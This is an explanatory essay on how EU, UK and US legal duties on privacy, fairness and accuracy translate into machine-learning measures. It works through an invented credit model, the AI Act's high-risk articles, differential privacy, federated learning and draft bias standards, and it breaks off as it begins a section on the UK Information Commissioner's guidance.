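# How legal duties on privacy and fairness map onto technical trade-offs in machine learning

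## The legal duties and the technical measures they must be matched with

Banks have scored loan applicants with statistical models for decades. A modern credit model learns from the records of past borrowers (their income, their debts and whether they repaid) and gives each new applicant a score, which the bank uses to approve or refuse the loan. The model should be accurate, because a bank that misjudges applicants loses money on some and turns away others who would have repaid. It should keep the past borrowers' records private, even from someone who obtains the finished model and studies it. It should also be fair to applicants whatever their sex, ethnic origin or religion.

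Engineers can measure privacy, fairness and accuracy, but changing one usually changes the others. Adding noise to hide individual borrowers reduces accuracy, and Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning*, report that the loss is often larger for disadvantaged groups because the training data contain fewer examples of them. Checking a model for fairness requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to, but privacy law discourages banks from collecting that information. The law requires a bank to attend to all three but mostly doesn't specify how much of one to give up for another, so someone has to decide.

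### The kinds of text, and whom they bind

The rules that affect the bank differ in legal force. An EU regulation, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 or the AI Act of 2024, applies directly to companies in every member state. A directive requires governments to write its content into national law, and much of European discrimination law takes this form. A regulator's opinion sets out how the authorities that enforce a law interpret it. A court can reject that interpretation, but a company that ignores it risks a fine from those authorities.

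Technical standards may matter more to an engineer, even though they look less important. If a company follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, the authorities presume that it meets the corresponding requirements of the AI Act. The European Commission requested such standards in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies that write them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines and only one published standard, on quality management. EU legislators gave the missing standards as one reason for postponing the Act's rules on high-risk systems, the listed uses that carry its heaviest duties. Credit assessment is one of these uses, and according to the National Law Review, the duties for it now start on 2 December 2027 instead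 of 2 August 2026.

A policy paper, such as the British government's 2023 white paper on AI, creates no duties for the bank. It sets out what the government hopes regulators and companies will do. An American executive order mainly directs federal agencies, but their work can then affect engineers indirectly. For example, NIST, the US government's standards institute, drafted guidance on measuring privacy in response to the October 2023 order. It published the final version, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), in March 2025.

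### The legal terms

If the bank builds its credit model itself, it is both a provider and a deployer under Article 3 of the EU AI Act. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so the bank counts as a provider even though it built the model for itself. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If the bank had bought the model from a software firm, the firm would be the provider and the bank only the deployer.

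The distinction matters because most of the Act's duties on bias fall on providers. In *It's complicated*, an analysis of the Act's non-discrimination rules, Meding (2025) points out that this is a weakness because a provider may not know where its customers will use the system, so its own tests may be too narrow or suit the wrong setting. For example, if a firm sells the same credit model to a student lender and a mortgage bank, the model will be used on two different populations of applicants.

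The GDPR's chapter of *General provisions* defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. A person can be identifiable indirectly, so a loan record without a name is still personal data if the postcode, birth date and salary together identify one borrower.

Article 9 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) prohibits the processing of special category data, with exceptions such as explicit consent. These are data that reveal a person's race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so the bank can compare its approval rates for women and men under the GDPR's ordinary rules. To compare ethnic groups,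 it must first qualify for one of the exceptions.

The GDPR's ordinary rules include data minimisation, which requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and "limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. They also include accuracy, which means that the records about a person are correct and up to date. Engineers may confuse this with a model's accuracy, but a model can be wrong about a third of applicants even if every record it was trained on is accurate in the GDPR's sense.

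The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) has the clearest wording on discrimination. It covers racial and ethnic origin and applies to goods and services available to the public as well as to jobs. It distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation on grounds of origin. A credit model that subtracts points for ethnicity discriminates directly, and as Meding notes, EU law does not require intent. Indirect discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate impact, occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of some origin at a "particular disadvantage", unless the rule has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. For example, a model that marks applicants down for having lived less than five years at their address may disadvantage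 some ethnic groups far more than others, even though it does not use ethnicity.

Numbers can matter at two points in such a case. First, an applicant must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The directive's preamble allows national rules to admit statistical evidence for this, but gives no figure for how large a disparity must be. The burden of proof then shifts to the bank. Avoiding bad loans is surely a legitimate aim, so the dispute will be about whether the five-year rule is necessary to achieve it. That depends on how much accuracy the bank would lose with a rule that harmed the group less, so the legal test of necessity already includes the trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

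### Three ways to measure fairness

The following table describes an invented year of lending. Groups A and B could be two ethnic groups, or men and women.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 630 | 180 |
| Would repay, refused | 90 | 70 |
| Would default, approved | 70 | 20 |
| Would default, refused | 210 | 230 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 500 |

The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups' rates of receiving a given prediction, here an approval. The bank approved 700 of 1,000 applicants in group A (70%) and 200 of 500 in group B (40%), so the gap is 30 percentage points. With more than two groups, someone has to choose which to compare. *PUFFLE* (Corbucci, Heikkilä and colleagues, 2024), a method for training models with set levels of privacy and fairness, compares each group with everyone outside it and takes the largest difference. The measure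 does not depend on whether applicants would have repaid. Its defenders like this because past discrimination may have shaped the repayment records, but critics object that a bank could close the gap by lending at random.

Equalised odds takes repayment into account by requiring every group to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. In lending, a false positive is an approved applicant who defaults, and a false negative is a refused applicant who would have repaid. If Ŷ is the decision, Y the true outcome and G the group, then P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G) must be the same for every group, both when y = 1 (would repay) and when y = 0 (would default).

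The model fails both conditions. Its false positive rate is 25% (70 of 280) in group A and 8% (20 of 250) in group B. Its false negative rate is 12.5% (90 of 720) in group A and 28% (70 of 250) in group B, so a creditworthy person from group B is more than twice as likely to be turned away as one from group A. The model also fails equal opportunity, a weaker requirement that drops the condition on defaulters and covers only people who would repay.

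Equal precision, also called predictive parity, requires that the same share of approved applicants repay in each group. In group A, 630 of the 700 people the bank approved repaid, and in group B, 180 of 200 did. Both shares are 90%, so the model is fair by this measure, and a bank that reported only this figure would be telling the truth.

All of these calculations use the same model. In group A, 72% of applicants would repay, compared with 50% in group B. When these rates differ between groups, an imperfect model cannot satisfy all the measures at once. Amsterdam ran into this conflict with its welfare fraud model.

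A real bank could not fill in the whole table either, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It can calculate approval rates from its own records, and precision once the loans have ended. To calculate the error rates, it must estimate what the refused applicants would have done, or lend to some of them as an experiment. Lenders therefore have a practical reason to prefer approval rates and precision, whether or not those are the right measures.

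Which of these counts as "particular disadvantage" depends on whom the law compares. The 30-point gap in approvals looks like the natural evidence if the comparison is between all applicants, but the false negative rates are more relevant if it is between creditworthy applicants. Direct discrimination, which compares people in a "comparable situation", resembles another notion in the survey by Chen and colleagues, individual fairness, under which similar people should get similar predictions. Applying individual fairness requires a formula for how similar two applicants are, and most of the dispute is over what that formula should be.

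### Measuring privacy

A bank that secures its loan files can still leak information from them through its model. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to tell whether a given person's record was in the training data. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model for a particular disease, where learning that someone's clinical record was used in training reveals information about that person's health. Similarly, if a bank trained a model only on customers who fell behind on their payments, learning that someone's record was in the training data would reveal that they had fallen behind.

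Differential privacy sets a limit on leaks of this sort. Take the bank's 1,500 loan records as a dataset x, and let x′ be the same records with one borrower, Maria, removed. Datasets that differ by a single added or removed element are neighbours. Training includes some randomness, so the training procedure M produces different models with different probabilities. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible results,

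P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality must also hold with x and x′ swapped. This means that the presence of one record can change the probability of any result only by a limited factor, plus a small allowance. DP-SGD, the standard way to train a model with this guarantee, limits each record's influence on training and adds random noise.

The privacy budget, ε, sets the factor. At ε = 0 the probabilities with and without Maria are identical (δ aside), so the model can learn nothing from her or anyone else. The factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 at ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. Suppose that training without Maria's data has a 1% chance of producing a model that would convince an attacker her data was included. With ε = 1, including her data can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. With ε = 8, the formula gives a ceiling far above 100%, so it sets no effective limit.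 An attacker may still fail, since real attacks often fall well short of the theoretical limit, but the formula no longer rules out success.

The second number, δ, is an allowance for outcomes that break the e^ε limit. Corbucci and colleagues use a common shorthand, describing it as the probability that the protection is compromised. If the bank picked one of its 1,500 customers at random and published that customer's whole file, it would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/1,500, despite the serious harm to that customer. Engineers therefore want δ well below one divided by the number of records.

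The definition has two limits that matter legally. First, it does not protect Maria from what the model learns about people like her. If short tenancies predict default, her short tenancy will count against her whether or not her record was in the training data. Second, the GDPR protects a natural person, but the mathematical guarantee covers whatever unit the engineer has chosen, so a privacy budget is very little help in judging compliance unless its unit is stated. Corbucci and colleagues distinguish instance-level privacy, which covers a single record, from user-level privacy, which covers everything that one participant contributes. If Maria has five loans in the data and the guarantee covers one loan at a time, the factor that applies to her as a person can grow from e^ε to e^(5ε). At ε = 1, that is an increase from about 2.7 to about 148.

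### Training without pooling the data

Several banks might build a better model together than any of them could alone, but they can hardly put all their customers' files in one place. Federated learning is a way around this. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced it at Google for mobile phones, whose text and photos are useful for training and awkward to copy to a data centre. The data holders, called clients, keep their data and exchange only models with a coordinating server. One round of their method, federated averaging, goes like this:

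1. The server selects some of the clients and sends them the current model.
2. Each client trains the model on its own data for a number of steps. At every step it works out, on a small batch of records, which change to the model's parameters would reduce the error, and moves them a little that way.
3. Each client sends its altered model back to the server.
4. The server averages the models, giving each client a weight equal to its share of the data.

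If client k holds n_k of the n records in that round and returns parameters θ_k, the new model is the sum of (n_k / n) · θ_k over the clients. Suppose three banks have 60,000, 30,000 and 10,000 customers, and after local training they return the values 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80 for one parameter. The server computes 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.44 and sends out the result at the start of the next round. The method is practical because clients take many local steps before reporting back. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than with a simpler scheme that synchronised after every step.

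Clients in a federated system keep their files local, but the models they send back carry traces of the data. Federated systems therefore often add differential privacy, and the banks must then decide who adds the noise. In the central version, as Corbucci and colleagues describe it, clients send their raw data to a trusted aggregator, which adds a modest amount of noise to the combined result. In the local version, each client adds noise before sending anything. Nobody has to trust the aggregator, but the total noise is larger and the model performs worse.

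The weighting pulls the shared model towards the customers of the bank that has 60,000 of them, and the small bank may end up with a model that fits its borrowers badly. Researchers call this a problem of client fairness, and some define a fair federated model as one that is about equally accurate for every client. Client fairness has little to do with discrimination law, because a model could be equally accurate at all three banks and still refuse the same ethnic group too often at each of them. Detecting this requires a combined table of approvals and repayments from all the banks, which no one has in federated learning. A single bank may not even be able to check its own lending, since if all its customers belong to one group, there is no second approval rate to compare.

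### Where a legal word fails to become a number

Matching a legal duty to a technical measure can fail in three ways: the law doesn't specify a measure, several measures fit the same word, or the measure is agreed but nobody has set a threshold.

The most basic problem is that these duties come without a measure. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases but, as Meding observes, never defines "bias". The GDPR requires that personal data be processed "fairly", but Meding does not regard fairness as a specific legal term and takes non-discrimination to be the closest legal concept. The legal scholars Davis and Schwemer, who trace the word through the GDPR, the AI Act and two other EU laws, also find its legal meaning unclear, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026). Data minimisation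 has the same problem, though less obviously. The GDPR does not make lost accuracy the test of what data is necessary. A bank could delete columns of its loan data one at a time and measure the effect on accuracy, but an engineer who counted columns or records would have as good a claim to be measuring minimisation.

The bank in the table above faces competing measures, under which "fair" could mean a gap of 30 points or perfect equality. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) sets out the same measures for a hiring tool and describes how the draft European standard on bias, prEN 18283, deals with the choice between them. The draft acknowledges that a provider cannot optimise every metric at once. Providers must identify the groups at risk, choose and justify a metric for each risk, and set their tolerance for error before they test. They record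 all of this in a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation.

Fixing the choice of metric beforehand helps prevent what Meding calls fairness hacking, in which someone tries several metrics and reports the flattering one. It protects only weakly against a provider who already knows its model, because the bank's engineers could guess without a test that precision will come out well. The draft's scope also depends on the provider's own view. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's page for the draft, includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their own specification of the system.

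The missing threshold is clearest in privacy. Specialists share a definition of differential privacy, and its strength is expressed as a number, ε, yet neither the GDPR nor the AI Act sets a value for it. A bank can therefore call a model "differentially private" at ε = 0.1 or at ε = 8, and the claim will sound the same to a customer. NIST gives the example of a software vendor who guarantees that nobody can re-identify a person in a database, and it wrote its guidelines partly so that buyers could judge such claims more consistently. Standards on AI risk also leave the threshold open. A draft on risk management that BSI, the British standards body, put out for comment requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

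There is a decent argument for leaving thresholds open, since a gap that would be intolerable in lending might be harmless in a music recommender, and a fixed limit encourages companies to do no more than meet it. But the argument depends on someone other than the provider eventually reviewing the threshold the provider picked. Napolitano doubts that this will happen often. Most providers of high-risk systems in employment, credit, education and welfare will assess their own compliance, and the bias profile will pass between them and the authorities. An applicant refused by a bank has no right to know in advance which fairness measure the bank chose or how large an error it accepted.

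## The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses, including credit, hiring, education, policing, migration and public benefits. Regulated products such as medical devices can also be high-risk if they contain AI. All high-risk systems must meet Articles 9, 10, 13 and 15, which cover most of what an engineer would have to measure.

The table below goes through the wording of the four articles. The middle column lists measures an engineer could reasonably choose, but none comes from the Act.

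| Phrase | Candidate measure | What stays undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining risk must be "acceptable" (Article 9(5)) | Each group's error rates, weighted by the harm an error does | How much risk is acceptable, and how to weigh a refused loan against a bad one |
| Tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" (Article 9(8)) | Any fairness or accuracy measure with a pass mark | Which measure, and what pass mark |
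| Biases "likely to" harm rights or lead to prohibited discrimination (Article 10(2)(f)) | Gaps between groups in recorded outcomes, approvals or errors | What counts as a bias, how likely is "likely", and which groups to compare |
| "Appropriate measures" against those biases (Article 10(2)(g)) | The gap before and after correction, and the accuracy lost | How small the gap must become, and at what cost |
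| "Sufficiently representative" data (Article 10(3)) | Each group's share of the data against its share of the population; records per group | Which population, and how close a match |
| "Sufficiently transparent" for deployers (Article 13(1)) | How often the deployer's staff interpret a score correctly | When they need to see results for each group |
| "Appropriate level of accuracy" (Article 15(1)) | Share of correct decisions, precision, false negative rate | Which errors matter more, and how many are too many |
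| Accuracy metrics declared in the instructions for use (Article 15(3)) | The chosen figure, with its margin of error | Whether the provider chose a relevant figure |
| "Appropriate level" of cybersecurity (Article 15(1)) | Success rate of membership inference attacks | Whether leaks from a trained model count, and how much is too much |
| Biased outputs that feed back into training (Article 15(4)) | Change in the gap from one retraining to the next | What reducing the risk "as far as possible" requires |

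The Act names no fairness measure and sets no threshold in any of these rows. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the choice falls to providers, to standard-setters and ultimately to whoever interprets EU discrimination law. Article 9(8) comes closest to setting a threshold. It requires providers to fix thresholds before testing, but lets them choose the values their own systems must meet.

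### Managing risk

Article 9 requires the provider to identify the system's risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, take measures against them, and repeat this until the remaining risk is acceptable. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. In the invented example of the bank's year of lending, a creditworthy applicant from group B had a 28% probability of being wrongly refused. Severity is harder to estimate, because the Act gives no unit for it and a refused mortgage may do far more damage than a refused credit card.

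*Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026), a student paper from a Stanford and Vienna law series, points out a gap in this procedure. The provider must estimate the risks of foreseeable misuse, but the duty to take measures refers only to risks from the intended use. If landlords started screening tenants with the bank's credit score, Article 9, read literally, would require the bank to assess the harm to tenants but not to address it. Deman acknowledges that this may be a drafting error.

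Of the four articles, Article 9(4) comes closest to a rule on trade-offs. It obliges providers to consider how the Act's requirements affect one another when they choose risk management measures. If adding noise to protect borrowers' records makes the model less accurate for a small ethnic group, the bank must consider both effects, but the Act does not rank them.

### Representative data

As amended, Article 10(3) requires data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 10*). The system's intended purpose determines whether data meet these standards.

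The obvious measure of representativeness compares each group's share of the data with its share of the population, but the result depends on which population is chosen. In the bank's hypothetical year, group B made up 33% of applicants (500 of 1,500) and 22% of borrowers (200 of 900). The bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so next year's training data will probably consist of the 900 borrowers. Those records cover all the bank's borrowers but underrepresent group B relative to its share of applicants. The phrase "intended purpose" points to applicants as the relevant population, because the model will score them, but the bank has no repayment records for the 600 it refused.

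Data can also have the right proportions but include too few people from a group to give reliable results. Suppose a test set contains 25 creditworthy people from group B and the model refuses 7 of them. The false negative rate is 28%, with a 95% margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Group A's rate of 12.5% falls inside that range, so the test could easily miss a real difference. The problem is worse for combinations of characteristics. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers often balance a test set for sex and for ethnicity separately, which can leave the results for black women unreliable.

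A provider may combine several data sets to meet the requirement, so a lender with few young customers could add another lender's records. But if the two lenders train a model jointly, it may be unclear which of them is the provider that has to check whether the data meet the requirement.

### Biases "likely to" lead to discrimination

Article 10(2)(f) requires providers to examine their data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law". Article 10(2)(g) requires appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. If the examination needs special category data, Article 4a sets the conditions for using it.

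The Act does not define bias, so Grazioso and colleagues define it as a system's tendency to systematically and unfairly disadvantage some people in favour of others. They distinguish it from statistical bias, where an estimate is consistently off, and from discrimination, which is a legal finding. Bias can cause discrimination, but a disparity between groups does not prove discrimination.

Examining the bank's records alone may reveal little. An engineer could compare repayment rates between the groups but would find no gap. Among the 900 borrowers, the rate is 90% in both groups, because the old model's decisions determined who entered the data. Article 10 emphasizes cases where outputs "influence inputs for future operations", which fits the bank, but it does not explain how to test for the problem. The bank would also have to examine the applications it refused.

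The Act also doesn't put a number on "likely to". Deman finds it unclear whether the provider must be certain of the harm or whether a probability is enough, and notes that Article 9 uses different words for risk. One way to make the phrase precise is a statistical test. *Implications of the AI Act for Non-Discrimination Law and Algorithmic Fairness* (Deck, Müller and colleagues, 2024) works through an example in which an employer must hire men and women at equal rates. It uses a z-test, which compares the gap in hiring rates with the gap that chance alone would often produce. The test can miss a real gap, and how often it does depends on factors that have little to do with fairness. With 1,800 male and 200 female applicants, the chance of a miss fell by 6 percentage points when the employer accepted 780 people instead of 980, although the gap between men and women was the same.

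The result of a significance test also depends on the number of applicants. At the usual 5% level, a lender with a million applicants in each group would fail with approval rates of 60.0% and 60.2%, while a lender with 100 in each group would pass with rates of 55% and 65%. The test can help establish that a gap is real, but someone still has to decide how large a gap the law tolerates.

Most of the candidate measures also assume a yes-or-no decision, so they can miss a bank that approves both groups equally often but gives group B mostly its most expensive loans. Grazioso and colleagues warn that the usual workaround, which compares one outcome with all the others combined, can hide such differences. Engineers can also compare only applicants with similar credit histories, which often shrinks the gap between groups. But credit history may be a proxy for ethnicity, and deciding whether it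 is a legitimate reason to refuse people resembles the legal question of justification.

### Accuracy, and what providers must declare

The Act's requirement of an "appropriate level of accuracy" is harder to measure than it sounds. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of an app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8% at detecting melanoma, a skin cancer. Melanoma is so rare that an app that always answered "no cancer" could score about as well across the whole population.

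Accuracy also has a broader meaning here than in machine learning. In its request for standards, the European Commission describes it as the system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, and distinguishes this from statistical accuracy. Providers can therefore choose their metrics. Under Annex IV, which covers technical documentation, they must name and justify those metrics. They must also report accuracy overall and for the specific groups on whom they intend the system to be used.

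How well reporting by group reveals unfairness depends largely on the metric. The bank's model made the right decision for 840 of 1,000 applicants in group A (84%) and 410 of 500 in group B (82%). A reader of the documentation who saw only these figures could easily miss that creditworthy applicants in group B were more than twice as likely to be refused as those in group A. In group A, 70 of the model's 160 mistakes were loans to people who would default, and 90 were refusals of people who would repay. In group B, 20 of its 90 mistakes were loans to people who would default, and 70 were refusals of people who would repay. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recommend reporting different metrics separately for this reason. A provider can also give one kind of error more weight, but then it has to put a number on how much worse that error is.

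Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. A bank that buys a model can then compare the declared accuracy with its own results. But Meding concludes that Article 13(1) probably does not require anyone to use a fairness measure. Even if it did, the provider would only have to document the result, not improve it.

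These articles give privacy less attention than fairness. The closest privacy counterpart to the accuracy requirement is the "appropriate level" of cybersecurity, which Deman takes to include resistance to attacks that extract personal data. A membership inference test would be a natural way to measure that resistance. However, the amended Act also lets certain systems meet the cybersecurity requirement by complying with the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products, and that compliance may not lead anyone to test what a trained model reveals about borrowers.

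### The principles of 2019

The articles are vague partly because they have their origins in ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which an expert group set up by the European Commission published in 2019. The guidelines' seven principles include technical robustness, privacy and data governance, transparency, and "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness". Recital 27 of the Act repeats the principles and refers to the guidelines by name. As quoted in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the recital explains the fairness principle as developing and using AI in a way that "includes diverse actors and promotes equal access".

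The AI Act's articles turn parts of the principles in its recitals into duties. Article 10 covers data governance, Article 13 covers transparency, and part of Article 15 covers robustness. The fairness principle appears mainly in the rules on bias. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding by themselves, so an applicant refused by a bank could not sue it for failing to promote equal access.

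Even when the principles are translated into tests, someone still has to choose a measure of fairness. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turns the fairness principle into checks for an assessor: whether someone examined the data for gaps in representation, whether the sampling was balanced, and whether the developers applied fairness metrics across protected groups. An assessor could pass the bank on the last check because of its equal precision.

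### Whether the Act strengthens discrimination law

Discrimination law continues to apply alongside the Act, and scholars disagree about how much the Act adds to it. Deck and colleagues, the most hopeful, argue that discrimination law relies too heavily on individuals suing, because a refused applicant rarely knows how a model treated other people and cannot inspect it. Fairness research has plenty of methods but depends on companies choosing to use them. By requiring providers to look for bias at the design stage, the Act could give these methods legal force and improve the enforcement of discrimination law.

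The text partly supports them. The examination in Article 10 is compulsory, and according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, breaching the high-risk requirements can lead to fines of up to €15 million. But Article 10 describes discrimination only by reference to what Union law already prohibits. Deck and colleagues acknowledge that the Act lacks a substantive standard of its own. They want democratically legitimate institutions to give guidance, with different metrics for different settings.

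They also contrast the forward-looking Act with discrimination law, which they say deals with individual cases after the fact. This contrast is too sharp because, as Grazioso and colleagues point out, the EU directives define indirect discrimination as a disadvantage that a rule "would" cause, so nobody has to suffer it first. A fairness audit before release can therefore produce evidence that counts under discrimination law.

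The Act also improves enforcement more for authorities than for applicants. Article 77 gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights access to a provider's documentation, which they now request through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products on sale. Equinet's *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025) is a guide to these powers for national equality bodies. Under Article 86, applicants have only a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision, and Deman doubts that this right covers the technical documentation needed to show a statistical pattern. A proposed directive on AI liability would have made disclosure in court easier, but the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

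Meding objects that the Act treats inputs and outputs inconsistently. Article 10 covers bias in the training, validation and testing data. The only rule aimed directly at biased outputs, Article 15(4), applies to systems that keep learning after release. The bank's model changes only when it is retrained, so on a strict reading neither article requires the bank to examine the 30-point gap in its approvals.

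The wording of the two articles supports this, but other parts of the Act narrow the gap. Annex IV requires providers to document the metrics they used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts", and Article 9 covers risks to fundamental rights whatever their source. It is also hard to see how a provider could judge whether a bias in the data is likely to lead to discrimination without running the model and looking at its decisions. Providers will probably have to measure outputs to comply. But if the data are fine and the unfairness comes from a design choice, such as the bank's cutoff score for refusing applicants, Article 10 does not clearly require a correction. The provider's duty then depends on what it considers an acceptable risk under Article 9.

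Deman reads the Act as product safety law. Its legal basis is the EU's power to regulate the internal market, and its tools (risk management, technical documentation, conformity checks) come from the rules for products such as toys and medical devices. Deman argues that these tools are suited to addressing bias, which engineers can quantify, but not discrimination, which takes a value judgement to identify, so a system could comply with every article and still discriminate.

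That last point is clearly right, since none of the four articles prohibits a discriminatory decision and Recital 45 leaves existing discrimination law untouched. But the text separates bias from discrimination less clearly. Article 10(2)(f) identifies certain biases by their legal consequences, so the engineer needs a legal judgement to complete the technical task. The lawmakers also seem to have wanted this connection. According to Meding, the first draft of Article 9 did not mention fundamental rights, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added them in 2022. Deman may also overestimate how well the Act handles bias, because product safety law works best with measurable limits and the Act has none for bias.

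### What the standards are meant to supply

EU product legislation normally sets the result a product must achieve and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues consider this workable for many traditional products but much harder for AI, where the right level of performance depends on the use and on whose errors count. Providers may ignore the standards, but they must then show compliance in another way.

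Several draft standards correspond to the phrases in the table. The draft on data quality, prEN 18284, defines metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. Other drafts cover accuracy and risk management.

The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, covers assessing and treating bias. According to DIN's summary, this includes bias in any data used to build or assess a system and bias from the algorithm's design. The draft therefore goes further than a strict reading of Article 10, which would cover only the data. Meding cautions that standard-setters have to work within the law and cannot necessarily add duties that the Act leaves out, though they sometimes do. If the design rules stay in the final standard, they would help when a bank's data are fine but its cut-off score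 is the problem.

Even a finished standard will probably not set a maximum acceptable gap between groups. Under the draft bias standard, providers choose and justify their own metrics, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to focus on procedure too. Standards bodies usually avoid hard questions of value, and researchers do not agree on acceptable error rates across different uses. Meding adds that a fairness standard can create a false sense of safety. A bank that follows one would have a well-documented gap between groups, and the presumption of compliance could make an authority less likely to question it.

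As of December 2026, prEN 18283 is still a draft. DIN lists an English version dated November 2026, two years after the project began. The draft must pass an enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment on it, and would then normally go to a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary exception that lets AI drafts skip the vote after a positive enquiry. Comments from the enquiry are then held for the next version of the standard. This saves time, but a well-founded objection to how the draft handles metrics might not change the first version that companies use. After that, the Commission must still cite the standard in the Official Journal.

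### The new dates

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules because both the standards and the national authorities were late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including credit, and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Commission may also limit some requirements for products where other EU legislation protects people equally well.

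The new dates apply whether or not the standards are finished. If prEN 18283 is still unfinished in December 2027, the bank will have to decide for itself what "likely to" and "appropriate" mean, and defend its interpretation to an authority that also has no agreed measure.

Under the regulation's preamble, a system lawfully on the market or in service before the relevant date can generally stay in use without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. A bank that introduces its credit model in November 2027 could therefore keep using it without the examination for bias. However, banks retrain such models regularly, and the preamble does not specify whether training the same design on data from new borrowers counts as a significant change.

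## The UK white paper and the US executive order of 2023

While EU legislators were still negotiating the AI Act in 2023, the British and American governments took a lighter approach, Britain in a policy paper and the United States in an order to federal officials. Both documents set out principles for AI that covered discrimination and left existing agencies to work out what the principles meant in practice. Neither gave a refused loan applicant, for example, a new right against the bank.

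### Five principles without a statute

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) is a white paper, a policy statement that ministers present to Parliament. It sets out five principles. AI systems should be safe, secure and robust; as transparent and explainable as their use requires; and fair. Someone should be accountable for each system, and people should be able to contest harmful decisions and obtain redress.

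The white paper covers data protection under fairness and has no separate privacy principle among its five. When regulators interpret fairness, they should consider data protection law along with equality and human rights law, consumer and competition law, and the rules of particular sectors, such as those of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises lenders. This hides the conflict between privacy and fairness, because a bank that collects less data about ethnic origin and a bank that collects more to test its model can both claim to follow the fairness principle.

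Under that principle, AI systems should not "discriminate unfairly against individuals or create unfair market outcomes". Everyone who develops or uses a system should also "consider definitions of fairness" that suit its use and the relevant law. A bank could consider all three measures from the invented year of lending, choose equal precision, and satisfy the principle. The government expected regulators to narrow the choice by publishing descriptions and illustrations of fairness for their own sectors. For a lender, those regulators include the FCA, the data protection regulator and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, and the government expected joint guidance where their responsibilities overlap.

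The government gave two main reasons for keeping the principles out of statute. The first was that "rigid and onerous" requirements could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond as the technology changed. The second was that regulators knew their own sectors, and the same technology can carry very different risks depending on its use. The white paper compares a chatbot that sorts customer requests for an online clothing shop with a similar one used in medical diagnosis. It also says regulators should weigh what is lost by not using AI, which a rule written only to prevent harm might leave out.

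After an initial period, the government expected to introduce a statutory duty requiring regulators to have "due regard" to the white paper's principles, unless its monitoring showed that the framework worked without one. The duty would have applied to the regulators, so a bank could not have broken it. The Conservatives lost office in 2024, and Britain still has no dedicated AI statute.

### What the Information Commissioner's guidance adds

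The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in Britain, published *How do we ensure fairness in AI?* (2023) on 15 March, two weeks before the white paper, so the most detailed British guidance on fairness in AI was not a result of the government's principles.

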